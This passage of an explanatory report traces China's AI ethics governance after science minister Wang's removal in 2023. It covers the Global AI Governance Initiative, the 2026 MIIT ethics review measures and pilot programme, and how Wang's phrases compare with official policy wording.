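Wang lost his authority in two steps. In October 2023 Yin Hejun, a former vice-minister at the science ministry, replaced him as its Communist Party secretary. South China Morning Post's *China names new science ministry chief to help lead hi-tech self-reliance drive* explains that this post ranks above minister. Wang remained minister until 24 October, when the national legislature removed him and appointed Yin, according to China Daily's *Yin Hejun appointed as minister of science and technology*.

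Between the two steps, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which calls for AI that is "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable" and always under human control. It repeats "ethics first" and closely follows the 2022 position paper on accountability and ethics review. The Initiative supports talks within the United Nations on a new institution to govern AI; Wang had not named the UN as a venue in 2019. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. In November 2025, the Chinese government submitted the Initiative again, to a UN panel on science and technology for development, as its *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025).

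At home, leadership on AI ethics moved to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The government consulted the public on draft ethics measures specifically for AI, and a trial version is now in force. GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) reproduces the notice of 20 March 2026, which lists MIIT first among ten issuing bodies and MOST fourth. Under Article 29 of the measures, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), MOST still coordinates supervision of science and technology ethics in general, while MIIT, with other departments, is responsible for AI ethics.

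The measures keep the 2023 procedure and still require expert review for the same three types of AI. They also allow organizations without a suitable committee to use outside service centres. Under Article 9, as in 2023, organizations must set up a committee only if they do sensitive research, although Geopolitechs writes in its introduction that every organization developing AI must have one. Organizations may skip the expert review where a registration, filing or approval for generative AI already covers ethics. Providers of some public chatbots may therefore never need an expert review.

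Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the measures a "guideline", which makes them sound more voluntary than they are. Violators face penalties under the laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. The measures also include a chapter on support for industry, which China Electronics News says is partly meant to lower compliance costs for smaller companies.

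Implementation of the system has only begun. In May 2026 MIIT started a pilot programme in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists guidance on setting up ethics committees among the programme's tasks, so some organizations probably still lacked them. MIIT also guided the action plan on international AI ethics governance released in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) mentions unnamed "relevant parties" alongside MIIT, but not MOST. The plan calls on countries to act on ethics throughout the AI life cycle and to develop "agile governance", a term the expert committee had used in 2019.

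### Whether the voluntary texts led to binding rules

CSET correctly observed that the Norms lacked enforcement, but this describes only the 2021 document. The ethics texts can also be read more favourably, as groundwork. Geopolitechs traces a line from the 2022 opinions, which set the overall design, through the 2023 review measures to those of 2026. In *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), the industry expert Wei Yiming similarly calls the latest measures an extension and refinement of the existing ethics system.

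The wording of the 2026 measures supports this reading. Reviewers must examine six aspects of a project, and five of them correspond to basic requirements in the Norms. The sixth, transparency, replaces the Norms' requirement to learn about ethics, which a committee could hardly check in a project proposal. The Chongqing Science and Technology Bureau (2024) also named the Norms among the legal and policy bases for its guide to ethics review. The guide's list of work that needs review includes the management, development, supply and use of AI, the same four activities that the Norms cover.

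The case is weaker for the generative AI rules, because their first article names four laws as the basis, including those on cybersecurity and personal information, and none of the ethics texts. The rules share some aims with the Norms, such as preventing discrimination, but they bind companies through legislation that the CAC and other regulators already enforced.

### Wang's phrases beside the official texts

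Official documents contain close parallels to several of Wang's statements, both before and after he spoke.

| Wang's statement | Earlier official wording | Later official wording |
|---|---|---|
| China should cooperate on AI laws, ethical norms and international rules (May 2019) | Xi's 2018 letter to the Shanghai conference: cooperation on law, ethics and governance | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs: governance frameworks, norms and standards "based on broad consensus" |
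| Promote development while strengthening ethical norms (February 2023) | Chinese government, 2022 opinions: "unifying innovation promotion and risk prevention" | Chinese government, generative AI rules: "equal emphasis on development and security" |
| AI systems "for all mankind" (March 2023) | Chinese government, position paper: "common well-being of all mankind" | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs: AI technologies that "benefit humanity" |

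In each case an official text came first, so Wang was repeating the government's language. He may still have helped shape it, since his ministry sponsored the expert committee and ran the ethics commission's secretariat. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) finds that China's approach grew out of exchanges within a fairly stable group of officials, academics and companies, led by government actors. In such a group it is hard to trace a phrase to one person.

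Wang's comparisons are easier to attribute to him. The engine, Lionel Messi and the double-edged sword appear in none of these rules and policy papers, though "double-edged sword" is a common expression that many other officials use.
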